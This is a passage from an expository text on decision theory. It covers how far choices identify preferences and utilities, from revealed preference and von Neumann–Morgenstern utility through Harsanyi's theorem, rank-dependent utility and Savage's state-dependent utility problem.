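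Alice can fail to learn Bob's preferences if the set is not closed. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and Bob prefers larger numbers. Alice offers him numbers arbitrarily close to 0, but never 0. After any finite number of choices, there is a smallest number she has offered, say 0.01. A utility function that starts at 1 for the option 0, falls to 0 at the option 0.005, and then climbs steadily back to 1 fits all of Bob's choices, because it rises over all the numbers he has seen. Yet it ranks 0 level with 1 as the best option. As Alice offers smaller numbers, she can move the dip closer to 0 and still fit the data. The preferences she infers then converge to a relation that treats 0 as level with every other number, so she never learns that Bob likes it least.

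Chambers and colleagues show that, when the options are baskets of goods, Alice can avoid this by considering only preferences that favour a basket with more of every good and satisfy a weak form of transitivity. She still has much to learn under that assumption, such as how many pears Bob would give up for an apple. They also show that she can recover his preference when he makes mistakes, if he is more likely to choose the better option in each pair than the worse one and she draws the pairs at random in a suitable way.

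### When more choices settle the numbers

Knowing the ordering does not give Alice a utility function, even approximately. Suppose she knows from the start that Bob ranks soup, pasta and curry in ascending order, and after k choices she assigns them the utilities 1/k, 2/k and 3/k. Each of these utility functions fits his ranking perfectly, but they converge to 0, 0 and 0, which represents complete indifference. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives a version of this example for choices under uncertainty. The utilities can still converge to indifference if Alice fixes their scale by making their squares sum to one. For large k, she can do this by adding the same constant, close to 0.577, to all three, and they will converge to three equal utilities.

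The remedy is a normalisation that changes only slightly when the ordering changes slightly. Chambers and colleagues credit Mas-Colell with proving that one exists for continuous preferences under very general conditions. He doubted there was a simple way to construct one, so they look for conventions that economists can use. For uncertain payments of money, they set the utility of the smallest sum to 0 and that of the largest to 1, and require that higher payments never be worse. With these conventions, the utilities converge if the estimated preferences do.

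The utility of a basket of goods can be defined without uncertainty as the number n such that Bob is indifferent between that basket and one with n units of every good. If he is indifferent between four apples with one pear and two of each fruit, the first basket has utility 2. Alice draws pairs of baskets at random from the whole range, and Bob must choose the better one with a probability that stays above one half by some fixed margin. She then picks the utility function that fits the most choices. Her estimates converge to the true function if either there is a common limit on how fast utility can change between nearby baskets, or Bob's preference between two baskets never changes when both are scaled by the same factor.

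The numbers still depend on the convention. If one basket scores 4 and another 2, this means only that Bob would trade the first for four of each fruit and the second for two of each. It does not mean that he likes the first twice as much, because squaring every utility would fit his choices equally well.

### How finely to describe the outcomes

All these results assume that the observer knows what the outcomes are. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, questioned whether choices alone can show what they are. In his best-known example, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the fruit basket, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. If the outcomes are "apple" and "nothing", she is inconsistent across menus, because adding a second apple reverses her choice.

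The guest likes apples but, out of politeness, does not want to take the last one. Her choices make sense once we describe the outcomes to reflect this. She ranks an apple with another left in the basket first, nothing second, and the last apple third. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something external to them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

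The same repair would make anyone's choices consistent with maximising utility. A customer might choose curry over pasta, pasta over soup, and soup over curry. If "curry when the alternative was pasta" and "curry when the alternative was soup" are different outcomes, her three choices involve six outcomes, each of which appears only once, so the choices no longer form a circle. She maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each she rejected.

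We can extend this to a whole life. A history is a complete record of the situations an agent meets and what she does in them. We can assign a history a utility of 1 if she does in every situation what she would in fact do there, and 0 otherwise. She maximises this function whatever she does. A stone that lies still also maximises such a function, if lying still counts as an action. A similar construction gives, for any policy, a reward function under which that policy is optimal.

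The argument assumes that an outcome may include any feature of the situation, even the agent's own actions, and that an agent may have any preferences at all between outcomes described in this way. If we grant both premises, it follows that every possible agent has a utility function that fits its behavior. This is a reason to think that fitting one is no achievement, and it does not show that the function describes what the agent wants. The function is also useless for prediction, because two agents who have behaved identically until today but will behave differently tomorrow have different functions, and the record so far fits both.

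An observer also could not test most of the ranking that the finer descriptions require. Nobody can offer the customer a choice between "curry when the alternative was pasta" and "soup when the alternative was curry", because any menu with both would make at least one description false.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome rejected the second premise. He argued that some differences between outcomes cannot rationally ground a preference, and that we should treat outcomes that differ only in those ways as the same. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repeats his example of Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. Maurice could say that staying home is a different outcome when he has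 turned down the mountains. Broome would accept this defence only if turning them down makes a difference that is rational to care about. Cowardice might be such a difference. If the customer in the café can say only that the alternative was pasta on one day and soup on another, she is choosing in a circle.

This reply restores some force to the requirement of transitivity, but it relies on something that cannot be observed from choices. Two observers could watch Maurice make the same choices and disagree about whether he is consistent, because they disagree about whether he has reason to care about cowardice. Anyone who agrees with David Hume that reason places no limits on what a person may want will have no grounds for excluding any differences between options, so transitivity will not rule out any choices Maurice could make.

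Relying on an outside assumption is not in itself a flaw. Koopmans could identify the demand for a good only by assuming that buyers do not respond to rain. But his assumption was about how buyers actually behave, whereas Broome's principle is about how it would be rational to behave. People sometimes care about differences they have no good reason to care about. A passenger who refuses row 13 may have an irrational preference, but an observer who treats all rows as the same outcome will misjudge what she wants and fail to predict where she sits.

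An observer interested in actual preferences can instead make an empirical assumption about which features a person responds to, and test it by varying those features. If the guest takes the last apple when she is alone in the kitchen, this supports the explanation that she was being polite at the table. The observer still has to assume that the two apples do not differ in some other way that matters to the guest.

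## Choices among lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery yields outcomes with stated probabilities, such as an apple if a coin lands heads and a plum if it lands tails. Choices among lotteries reveal more than choices among sure outcomes, because a person deciding whether to take a risk must weigh how much she could gain against how much she could lose. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey pointed this out in 1926. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They gave conditions under which a person's preferences among lotteries can be represented as maximising average utility, and proved that her utilities are then unique except for their unit and zero point.

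### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern a person's preferences among all lotteries over some set of outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of one. Two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity, are the conditions that define a preference ordering, now applied to lotteries. The other two must hold for any lotteries A, B and C:

- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers some lottery between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other lottery between A and C.
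- Independence: she ranks A at least as high as B exactly when she ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every p above zero.

She must also care only about the final probabilities of the outcomes. For example, a bet that wins a prize only if two coin tosses both come up heads must be as good to her as a single draw with a one in four chance of winning it.

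Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. Someone would violate it if they ranked a dollar above nothing, and nothing above death, yet refused any gamble for the dollar that carried a chance of death, however small. No finite utility for death could explain this refusal, since a small enough chance of death would then be worth taking. Independence, the most disputed axiom, requires that someone who prefers a pear to a plum also prefers a coin toss for a pear or an apple to a coin toss for a plum or an apple, because the two tosses differ only in what they get when they don't win the apple.

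The theorem states that her preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under L and M. Each sum is an average of utilities weighted by probability, or expected utility. The uniqueness clause adds that another function v can replace u in this formula if and only if v = au + b, with a greater than zero. In other words, v must be a positive affine transformation of u.

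### Measuring utility with lotteries

Suppose a person likes apples best and plums least, with pears in between. The observer assigns the apple a utility of 1 and the plum a utility of 0, then offers her a choice between a pear and a lottery that yields an apple with probability p and otherwise a plum. When p is close to 0 she takes the pear, and when it is close to 1 she takes the lottery. At some probability in between she is indifferent. If that probability is 0.7, the pear has a utility of 0.7.

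A lottery might give someone a 0.2 chance of an apple, a 0.5 chance of a pear and a 0.3 chance of a plum. If she likes a pear exactly as much as a lottery with a 0.7 chance of an apple and a 0.3 chance of a plum, then by independence we can replace the pear with that lottery, and the result will be just as good to her. She now has a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 chance of an apple and otherwise gets a plum. If we assign utilities of 1 to the apple, 0.7 to the pear and 0 to the plum, 0.55 is also the expected utility of the original lottery. We can reduce any lottery over the three fruits to a chance of an apple in the same way, and she prefers a higher chance to a lower one, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

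The same indifference explains the uniqueness clause. If the expectation of another function v also fits her preferences, then

v(pear) = 0.7v(apple) + 0.3v(plum) = v(plum) + 0.7[v(apple) − v(plum)].

Setting a = v(apple) − v(plum) and b = v(plum) gives v = au + b for all three fruits.

Choices between pairs of fruits could not distinguish the utility functions (100, 99, 1) and (100, 2, 1), but choices involving lotteries can. A person choosing between the second fruit for certain and a lottery over the first and third would be indifferent when the probability of getting the first fruit was about 0.99 under the first function and about 0.01 under the second.

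The method does not need a best or a worst outcome. If the observer had given the pear a utility of 1 and the plum a utility of 0, the same indifference would imply that the apple had a utility of 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Using expected utility to find the utilities need not be circular. Measuring anything hidden requires a behavioural model, and the observer can test this one on lotteries that she did not use for the measurement. She also has to assume that the person accepts the stated probabilities, since otherwise the indifference at 0.7 would reflect the person's beliefs as well as their utilities.

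Real records contain a limited number of choices, so a range of utility functions usually fits them, even when the choices fit the model perfectly. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) shows how to compute bounds on a person's risk aversion from such a record. If the bounds have zero width, a utility function with constant risk aversion fits the choices. Otherwise, the person's risk aversion must vary with income, and the width measures how much it must vary.

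### Changing the unit and the zero

A positive affine transformation of utility, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes a lottery's expected utility from E to aE + b, where a is positive. This preserves the order of expected utilities, so no choice changes. With a = 50 and b = 10, for instance, the utilities of the apple, pear and plum go from 1, 0.7 and 0 to 60, 45 and 10. On both scales, the gap between the apple and the pear is three sevenths of the gap between the pear and the plum. Given the model, choices among lotteries identify such ratios of differences, but not the ratio of one fruit's utility to another's.

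Choices among lotteries do not identify comparisons of utility between people, because we can rescale each person's utilities separately. Suppose we have one apple and one pear to divide between Ann and Ben. If we set the utility of an apple to 1 and of a plum to 0 for both, a pear has utility 0.7 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben. The total utility is 1.7 if Ben gets the apple and 1.2 if Ann does, which suggests giving it to Ben. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 changes none of her choices, but the totals become 8 and 10.2, which suggests giving the apple to Ann.

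Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 is therefore harmless for predicting what Ann or Ben will choose, but not for deciding who should have the apple. The second use assumes that the difference between a plum and an apple matters equally to both of them, and their choices provide no evidence for that.

### Unique only as an expectation

The uniqueness clause covers only functions whose expectation gives the person's ranking of lotteries. Any increasing function of expected utility, such as its square when utilities are never negative, also gives that ranking.

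Suppose an outcome's goodness for her is v = u². The apple has a goodness of 1, the pear 0.49 and the plum 0. She is still indifferent between the pear and a 0.7 chance of the apple, but the average goodness of that lottery is 0.7. She accepts a sure goodness of 0.49 in place of a risky average of 0.7, so she counts as risk-averse in goodness. If goodness were the square root of u instead, the pear would have a goodness of about 0.84, and she would count as risk-seeking in goodness.

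All these accounts predict the same choice from every set of lotteries, so the person's choices identify cardinal goodness only given an assumption about her attitude to risk. If we assume that she maximises expected goodness, we can identify goodness up to its unit and zero. But if she could be maximising the expectation of any increasing function of goodness, we learn only how she ranks the outcomes, which choices without risk would already have shown.

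Economists recognised early that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities might not measure anything beyond choices under risk. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, notes that Leonard Savage warned against confusing them with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists and philosophers also use "utility" for how good something is for a person, and that this has led to mistakes since the mid-twentieth century.

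### Harsanyi's theorem and the Sen–Weymark objection

The ambiguity does not affect predictions of a person's choices, but it matters to anyone who wants to add up people's well-being. Utilitarians hold that the best state of affairs is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist John Harsanyi tried to justify adding well-being in this way in papers of 1953 and 1955, which Mongin and Pivato (2018) credit with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

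Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall does too. Its third assumption is a Pareto principle. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that we can represent the overall ranking by a sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with a suitable choice of unit for each person. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls such rules "weighted utilitarian", because the units act as weights.

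Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not measure well-being, and John Weymark developed the objection. Suppose Ann and Ben both give the pear a utility of 0.7, and that we somehow know their scales match. We can give them a pear each, or give one an apple and the other a plum. The pears have a total utility of 1.4, against 1 for the apple and plum. But if well-being is the square of utility, the pears give a total well-being of only 0.98, while the apple and plum still give 1, so a utilitarian should choose the apple and plum.

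On this view, Harsanyi's ranking is prioritarian rather than utilitarian. It ranks policies by the sum of the square roots of people's well-being, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The same ranking is thus utilitarian on one scale of well-being and prioritarian on another, and people's choices among lotteries do not show which scale is right.

Harsanyi replied that if we evaluate policies by adding von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, refusing to call them welfare only hides that we are utilitarians. He was right that the label does not affect the ranking of policies. If his assumptions hold, it makes no difference to Ann and Ben whether we say the two pears produce more total well-being or give priority to the worse off.

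But someone who wants to maximise the total of u² has to reject one of his assumptions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann gets the apple and Ben the plum, or the reverse. Each would rather have a pear for certain, since the pear has a utility of 0.7 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5. Yet the total of u² is 1 however the coin lands, and only 0.98 if both get pears. This person would therefore toss the coin even though Ann and Ben both prefer the pears, which violates the Pareto principle.

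### Greaves's defence

Sen and Weymark's objection assumes that "well-being" already refers to some cardinal scale, which might differ from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the word may never have been so precise. She imagines people storing cubic packages who ask whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or volume. Ordinary talk about size does not settle which they mean.

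Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, or that a hundred dollars benefited a poor person more than a rich one. Greaves thinks such remarks probably did not single out one cardinal scale. If so, Harsanyi made a vague concept precise, rather than replacing it with another, when he tied well-being to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Physicists did the same after relativity, when they distinguished two quantities that Newtonians had called "mass". With well-being understood this way, Harsanyi's theorem supports weighted utilitarianism. Greaves accepts that it does not support unweighted utilitarianism, because the individuals' rankings do not provide a common unit.

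Greaves's argument depends on whether a rival scale has an independent claim to be the true one, and she considers three. If well-being is happiness, we might count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or use whatever physical quantity happiness depends on in the brain, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. But either measure may be a poor guide to how much the difference between the states matters to the person. We might also measure well-being as a sum of separate contributions from things like health and housing, but this works only if the value of each does not depend on the others, which is implausible. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for which gains. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" refers either to this scale or to no single scale.

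Harsanyi's opponents can use this defence too. If "well-being" could mean either u or u², a writer who chooses u² respects earlier usage as much as Harsanyi did, and may call the same ranking prioritarian. Greaves would accept that neither writer has discovered what well-being really is. Sen thought there was something to discover, and appealed to introspection about the size of differences in well-being. Greaves replies that feeling able to introspect an answer does not show that the question has one. But people's reports of how much better one outcome is than another could be a further kind of data. If those reports consistently matched one scale, that would be some reason to think "well-being" had a definite meaning.

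### Dietrich's measure of welfare

In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2026) sides with Sen and Weymark, but tries to measure well-being, which he calls welfare, from the same preferences among lotteries that Harsanyi used. He treats von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as the joint result of the welfare that outcomes give a person and her attitude to risk in welfare. If her utility rises more and more slowly with wealth, each extra dollar may add less welfare than the last while she is neutral towards risk in welfare, or the same welfare while she is averse to that risk. Each extra dollar may even add more welfare than the last, if she is averse enough.

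To narrow the possibilities, Dietrich assumes that her attitude to risk in welfare is constant. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as a sure 1.4, for example, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a sure 2.4. Given some smoothness conditions, he proves that welfare then has the form

W = log(ρU + 1)/ρ,

where U is one of her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. The number ρ is negative if she is averse to risk in welfare and positive if she is fond of it. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes W = U, which is Harsanyi's view. Welfare is still only partially identified, because ρ and the unit and zero of U remain open.

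He next assumes that for every real number, some possible situation has that level of welfare. This fixes ρ if U is unbounded in at least one direction. For example, if U has a lower limit but no upper one, W can fall without limit only if ρU + 1 falls to zero at that limit. A convention for the unit and zero then leaves exactly one welfare function.

Suppose a person's utility for wealth of x dollars is √x, and the convention sets welfare to 0 and its slope to 1 at $100. Dietrich's formula gives

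W(x) = 100 log(x/100).

Suppose a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of her wealth in dollars. She is indifferent between $100 and an even chance of $25 or $225, because the average of 5 and 15 is 10. She is averse to risk in money, since the lottery's average payoff is $125. But if her welfare is measured by the logarithm of her wealth, the lottery's average welfare equals the welfare of only $75, so on this measure she is fond of risk in welfare. Dietrich derives the same logarithmic function for everyone whose willingness to gamble a given fraction of their wealth does not depend on how wealthy they are. The measure assigns all such people the same welfare at the same wealth and attributes differences in how cautious or bold they are to ρ.

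The result depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited welfare. The function √x, combined with neutrality towards risk in welfare, also fits all of this person's choices and satisfies the assumption of a constant attitude. It is excluded only because it cannot fall below zero. Someone who thinks that losing all one's money can make life only so bad would have no reason to reject it.

The value of ρ also depends on utility at extremes that no observer could fully explore. Two utility functions might agree on every sum from one cent to a trillion dollars but differ below one cent, where one approaches a limit as the sum nears zero and the other falls without bound. The first could be √x, which gives the logarithmic measure. The second has no limit in either direction, so ρ is zero and welfare equals utility. The two functions would imply different welfare for ordinary sums, although they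 agree on every lottery over those sums. In practice, Dietrich recommends fitting a utility function from a standard family, so the choice of family determines how utility behaves at the extremes.

Dietrich acknowledges that other assumptions would yield other measures, and he defends the constant attitude with further principles about consistency over time and differences in welfare. He also applies the measure to policy, arguing that Harsanyi implicitly made society neutral towards risk in welfare even when its members are not. His alternative, "risk-impartial utilitarianism", gives society the average of their attitudes.

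### Curved utility or weighted probabilities

In every account so far, the person's choices fit expected utility. When they do not, her caution may affect how she uses the probabilities as well as her utilities.

Suppose a person is indifferent between $25 and a lottery with an even chance of $0 or $100. Expected utility explains this if her utility for money is its square root, because √25 = 5 is halfway between √0 = 0 and √100 = 10. Her utility may instead be linear, with the better outcome given a weight of 0.25 rather than its probability of 0.5. The lottery is then worth 0.25 × $100 + 0.75 × $0 = $25.

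The second explanation belongs to the family of rank-dependent utility theories. The person gives the better of two outcomes a weight w(p) that depends on its probability p, and gives the worse outcome the remaining weight, 1 − w(p). Expected utility is the special case w(p) = p. Wakker and Yang (2021) point out that the Gini index, a measure of inequality, was a precursor of such theories, because we can reinterpret probabilities as shares of a population. Someone might be reluctant to let half the people have $100 and the other half nothing, and this could likewise reflect the falling value of extra money or a dislike of inequality itself.

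Many more lotteries might not separate the two explanations. Suppose w(p) = p², which gives an even chance a weight of 0.25. A lottery that pays m dollars with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is then worth p²m dollars to someone with this weighting and linear utility. It is worth the same to someone with square-root utility who does not distort probabilities, because her expected utility is p√m, the utility of p²m dollars. An observer who offered only lotteries with a single prize could therefore never tell these two people apart.

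Lotteries with two prizes can distinguish the person with square-root utility from the person who weights probabilities. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of $100 or $25, and another gives a 75 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The second lottery is the first with the $25 replaced by an even chance of $100 or nothing. By independence, someone who is indifferent between $25 and that even chance should also be indifferent between the two lotteries. The person with square-root utility values both lotteries at $56.25, but the person who weights probabilities values the first at $43.75 and the second at $56.25.

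People also make choices that the shape of a utility function alone cannot explain. Maurice Allais described such a case in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from each option, so the independence axiom rules out this reversal.

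People may have curved utility and weight probabilities at the same time, so an observer needs a way to measure one without knowing the other. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published such a way, the trade-off method, in 1996. The observer fixes two large sums, say $121 and $100, and asks for the amount x₁ that would make the person indifferent between

an even chance of $121 or $0, and an even chance of $100 or x₁.

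She then replaces the $0 with x₁ and asks for the x₂ that would restore indifference:

an even chance of $121 or x₁, and an even chance of $100 or x₂.

Let k be the weight on the better outcome, whatever it may be. The two answers imply that

(1 − k)[u(x₁) − u(0)] = k[u(121) − u(100)],
(1 − k)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = k[u(121) − u(100)].

The right-hand sides are equal, so the step in utility from $0 to x₁ equals the step from x₁ to x₂. This holds for any k strictly between 0 and 1, so the observer does not need to know k. Someone with square-root utility and undistorted probabilities would answer $1, $4, $9 and so on up to $100. The widening gaps show that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Someone with linear utility and a weight of 0.25 would answer $7, $14, $21 and so on, in equal steps.

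Once the observer knows the utilities, they can work out the weight from the original lottery. The utility of $25 is halfway from the utility of $0 to that of $100 for the first person and a quarter of the way for the second, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. Because each question uses the previous answer, a careless early answer distorts all the later ones.

### What remains open in Buchak's theory

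The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a person who weights probabilities in this way may be perfectly rational. In her theory, the value of a lottery with two outcomes is

u(worse) + r(p)[u(better) − u(worse)],

where u describes how much she values the outcomes and r describes her attitude to risk. If her preferences satisfy the theory's axioms, r is unique and u is unique up to its unit and zero.

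As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this uniqueness holds only within one form of representation. If goodness is the square of u, we can rewrite Buchak's formula in terms of the square root of goodness and predict the same choices. The trade-off method finds equal steps in u, and these are equal steps in goodness only if the agent's attitude to risk affects r but not u. Dietrich notes that Buchak and Wakker accept this separation, which makes utility a measure of welfare. He rejects it because he thinks attitudes to risk in welfare also affect utility.

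Defenders of expected utility can also redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may feel worse than getting nothing in a lottery that one would probably have lost anyway. If these are different outcomes, the choices in Allais's example no longer violate independence, and curved utility can explain them without probability weighting. Whether to accept the redescription depends on whether people care about that difference. The same problem arose with the last apple in the basket.

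Even an observer who knows a person's weights may not know the reason for them. Someone who gives a weight of 0.25 to the better outcome of a fair coin toss may know that its chance is a half and prefer to be cautious, as Buchak's theory allows. Or she may suspect that whichever side she needs will fail to come up. The two attitudes could lead to the same choice in every lottery she is offered, but an adviser should respect the first and might try to correct the second.

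## Savage's theorem and the split between belief and utility

Someone deciding whether to plan a picnic or buy a house seldom knows the relevant probabilities and has to judge them for herself. Her choices therefore reflect both her beliefs and her utilities, and an observer can see neither. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which an observer could apparently work out both from her choices. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits him with the first sound derivation of this kind, since Frank Ramsey's earlier one was incomplete. But Savage's method recovers her true beliefs only if each outcome is worth the same to her whatever else happens, and an observer cannot tell from her choices whether that is so.

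### States, outcomes and acts

A state is a way the world might be, described fully enough to settle everything the person is unsure about. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains tomorrow. An act assigns an outcome to every state. A $10 bet on rain, for example, yields $10 in every state with rain and nothing in the others. Savage assumes that the person has preferences among all possible acts, including constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. Her preferences among constant acts give her ranking of outcomes.

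If her preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there are a probability function p and a utility function u such that she ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) The formula is the same as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that the probabilities are now the person's own.

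### The postulates

Savage's first postulate, P1, is that the agent's preferences among acts are complete and transitive. The next two, P2 and P3, come from an idea he called the sure-thing principle. He imagined a businessman who is considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman decides he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage did not make this principle a postulate, because stating it exactly would have required further assumptions about knowledge. He used it informally to motivate both P2 and P3, although most later writers apply the name to P2 alone.

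Under P2, a preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they differ. If someone prefers a picnic to a boat trip when both would be replaced by a museum visit if it rains, she should still prefer the picnic when both would be replaced by a film instead. P2 is the counterpart of the independence axiom for lotteries, and choices like those in Allais's example violate it. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, given P1, P2 is equivalent to a rule for reasoning case by case. The rule applies to any two acts f and g when the states are divided into several events. If, on each event, replacing g with f while holding everything else fixed never makes an act worse for her, then f is at least as good as g overall.

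P3 requires her ranking of outcomes to be the same in every event except null events, where what she gets never affects her preferences between acts. If she prefers $20 to $10 and rain is not a null event, she must also prefer an act that yields $20 in rain to one that yields $10 in rain and is otherwise identical. P3 limits what we can call an outcome. Most people would rather have an umbrella than sunglasses in the rain and the reverse in the sun, so "umbrella" and "sunglasses" cannot count as outcomes, though "staying dry" might.

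Under P4, the prize does not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. If she would rather win $100 on rain than on snow, she would also rather win $5 on rain than on snow. Without P4, bets with different prizes could give conflicting rankings of how likely the events are. *Independent postulates for subjective expected utility* repeats the titles that Glenn Shafer gave these postulates in 1986, including "Value can be purged of belief" for P3 and "Belief can be discovered from preference" for P4.

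The remaining postulates are more technical. P5 requires that she prefer some outcome to another. P6 is a continuity condition. If she prefers f to g, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing what either act yields there would not reverse her preference, however good or bad the new outcome. This requires infinitely many states. P7 extends the theorem to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Together the postulates imply that utility must be bounded, which Savage had not foreseen. Wakker says that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered this later. Dietrich's measure of welfare requires utility to be unbounded in at least one direction, so it does not apply to anyone who satisfies all the postulates.

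### From bets to probabilities and utilities

The observer first uses the person's choices between bets to rank events by how likely she thinks they are. If she would rather win $100 on rain than on snow, the observer infers that she thinks rain is more likely. P4 ensures that she would make the same choice with another prize. P2 ensures that her preference stays the same when both bets also pay on the same third event, such as fog, as it should if the ranking reflects probabilities.

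To turn the ranking into numbers, the observer compares rain with events whose probabilities are easy to work out. Suppose the person regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of them, but would rather bet on any 308 than on rain, her probability for rain lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. With twenty tosses, the observer could find it to within one part in a million. Savage does not need a coin, because P6 guarantees that the states can be divided this finely.

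Once every event has a probability, every act yields its outcomes with known probabilities and so amounts to a lottery. Savage shows that the person is indifferent between acts that amount to the same lottery and that her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The observer can then measure utilities with lotteries as before.

By the theorem's uniqueness clause, only one probability function p fits her choices, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Her choices therefore seem to identify her beliefs completely and her utilities up to a unit and a zero point.

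### The same choices from other beliefs

The clause is correct, but it compares only those representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many states and that p is positive in all of them. Let q be any other probability function that is positive in every state, and define a separate utility function for each state:

v_s(x) = p(s)u(x)/q(s).

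Then, for every act f,

Σ q(s)v_s(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)u(f(s))/q(s)] = Σ p(s)u(f(s)).

Every act has the same expected utility as before, so the person's ranking of acts doesn't change. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) calls this the simplest way to raise the problem. Utility is state-dependent when the same outcome has different utility in different states.

Suppose an observer finds that a person's choices fit a probability of 1/2 for rain and 1/2 for sun. They fit a probability of 1/4 for rain and 3/4 for sun equally well, if we multiply her utilities by (1/2)/(1/4) = 2 in rain and by (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 in sun. Take a bet that gives her an outcome of utility 10 if it rains and another that gives her an outcome of utility 8 if it is sunny, with nothing otherwise. The original account compares

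1/2 × 10 = 5 with 1/2 × 8 = 4,

while the alternative compares

1/4 × 20 = 5 with 3/4 × 16/3 = 4.

She prefers the bet on rain by 5 to 4 under both accounts. Under the second, she thinks rain is only a third as likely as sun, but a prize is worth three times as much to her when it rains. Perhaps she spends fine days in the park for free and needs money only when she has to stay indoors.

The observer is free to choose q. Suppose one person bets as if the chance of rain were 90 per cent and another as if it were 10 per cent. Both could be described as believing that the chance is 50 per cent, if the first person's utilities are multiplied by 1.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it doesn't, and the second person's by 0.2 when it rains and 1.8 when it doesn't. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could in this way attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's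 postulates, however differently they behave.

The alternative account must rescale the utility of everything in a state. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires who each fund research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. April thinks the research has a 10 per cent chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks it has a 0.001 per cent chance and that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion. For both, the expected value is equal to saving a billion lives, and the post concludes that behaviour alone cannot distinguish them.

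That is true of the grant, but we could also offer them a ticket that pays $1,000 if the research works. If money is worth the same to them whether or not the research works, April should pay up to about $100 for the ticket and Autumn up to about one cent. To match April in every choice, Autumn would have to value everything, including the $1,000, about 11,000 times as much when the research works as when it doesn't.

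A commenter on the post suggests that evidence would also distinguish such people, because the same evidence that raises a probability of 10 per cent to 18 per cent raises one of 90 per cent only to 95 per cent. This again works only if some payoffs are left unchanged. Suppose the barometer falls, which is three times as likely before rain as before sun. On the first account, the person's probability for rain rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and her two bets are now worth 7.5 and 2. On the second, it rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the bets are worth 10 and 8/3. Every expected utility on the second account is 4/3 times that on the first, so she still makes the same choices on both.

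### Why P3 and P4 do not help

Savage included P3 and P4 to prevent the state from affecting how the person values outcomes, but they rule out only some such effects. Doubling every utility in rain leaves the ranking of outcomes there unchanged, so P3 still holds. P4 holds because each state's multiplier is the same for all prizes. In the example, she is indifferent between winning a prize on rain and winning it on sun, whether the prize is $100 or $5, even if she thinks sun is three times as likely.

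A stricter postulate would not solve the problem, because the two accounts imply the same preferences among acts, and any condition on those preferences therefore holds on both accounts or on neither. Baccelli credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane with making this point most forcefully. They wrote that state-independent utility is "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

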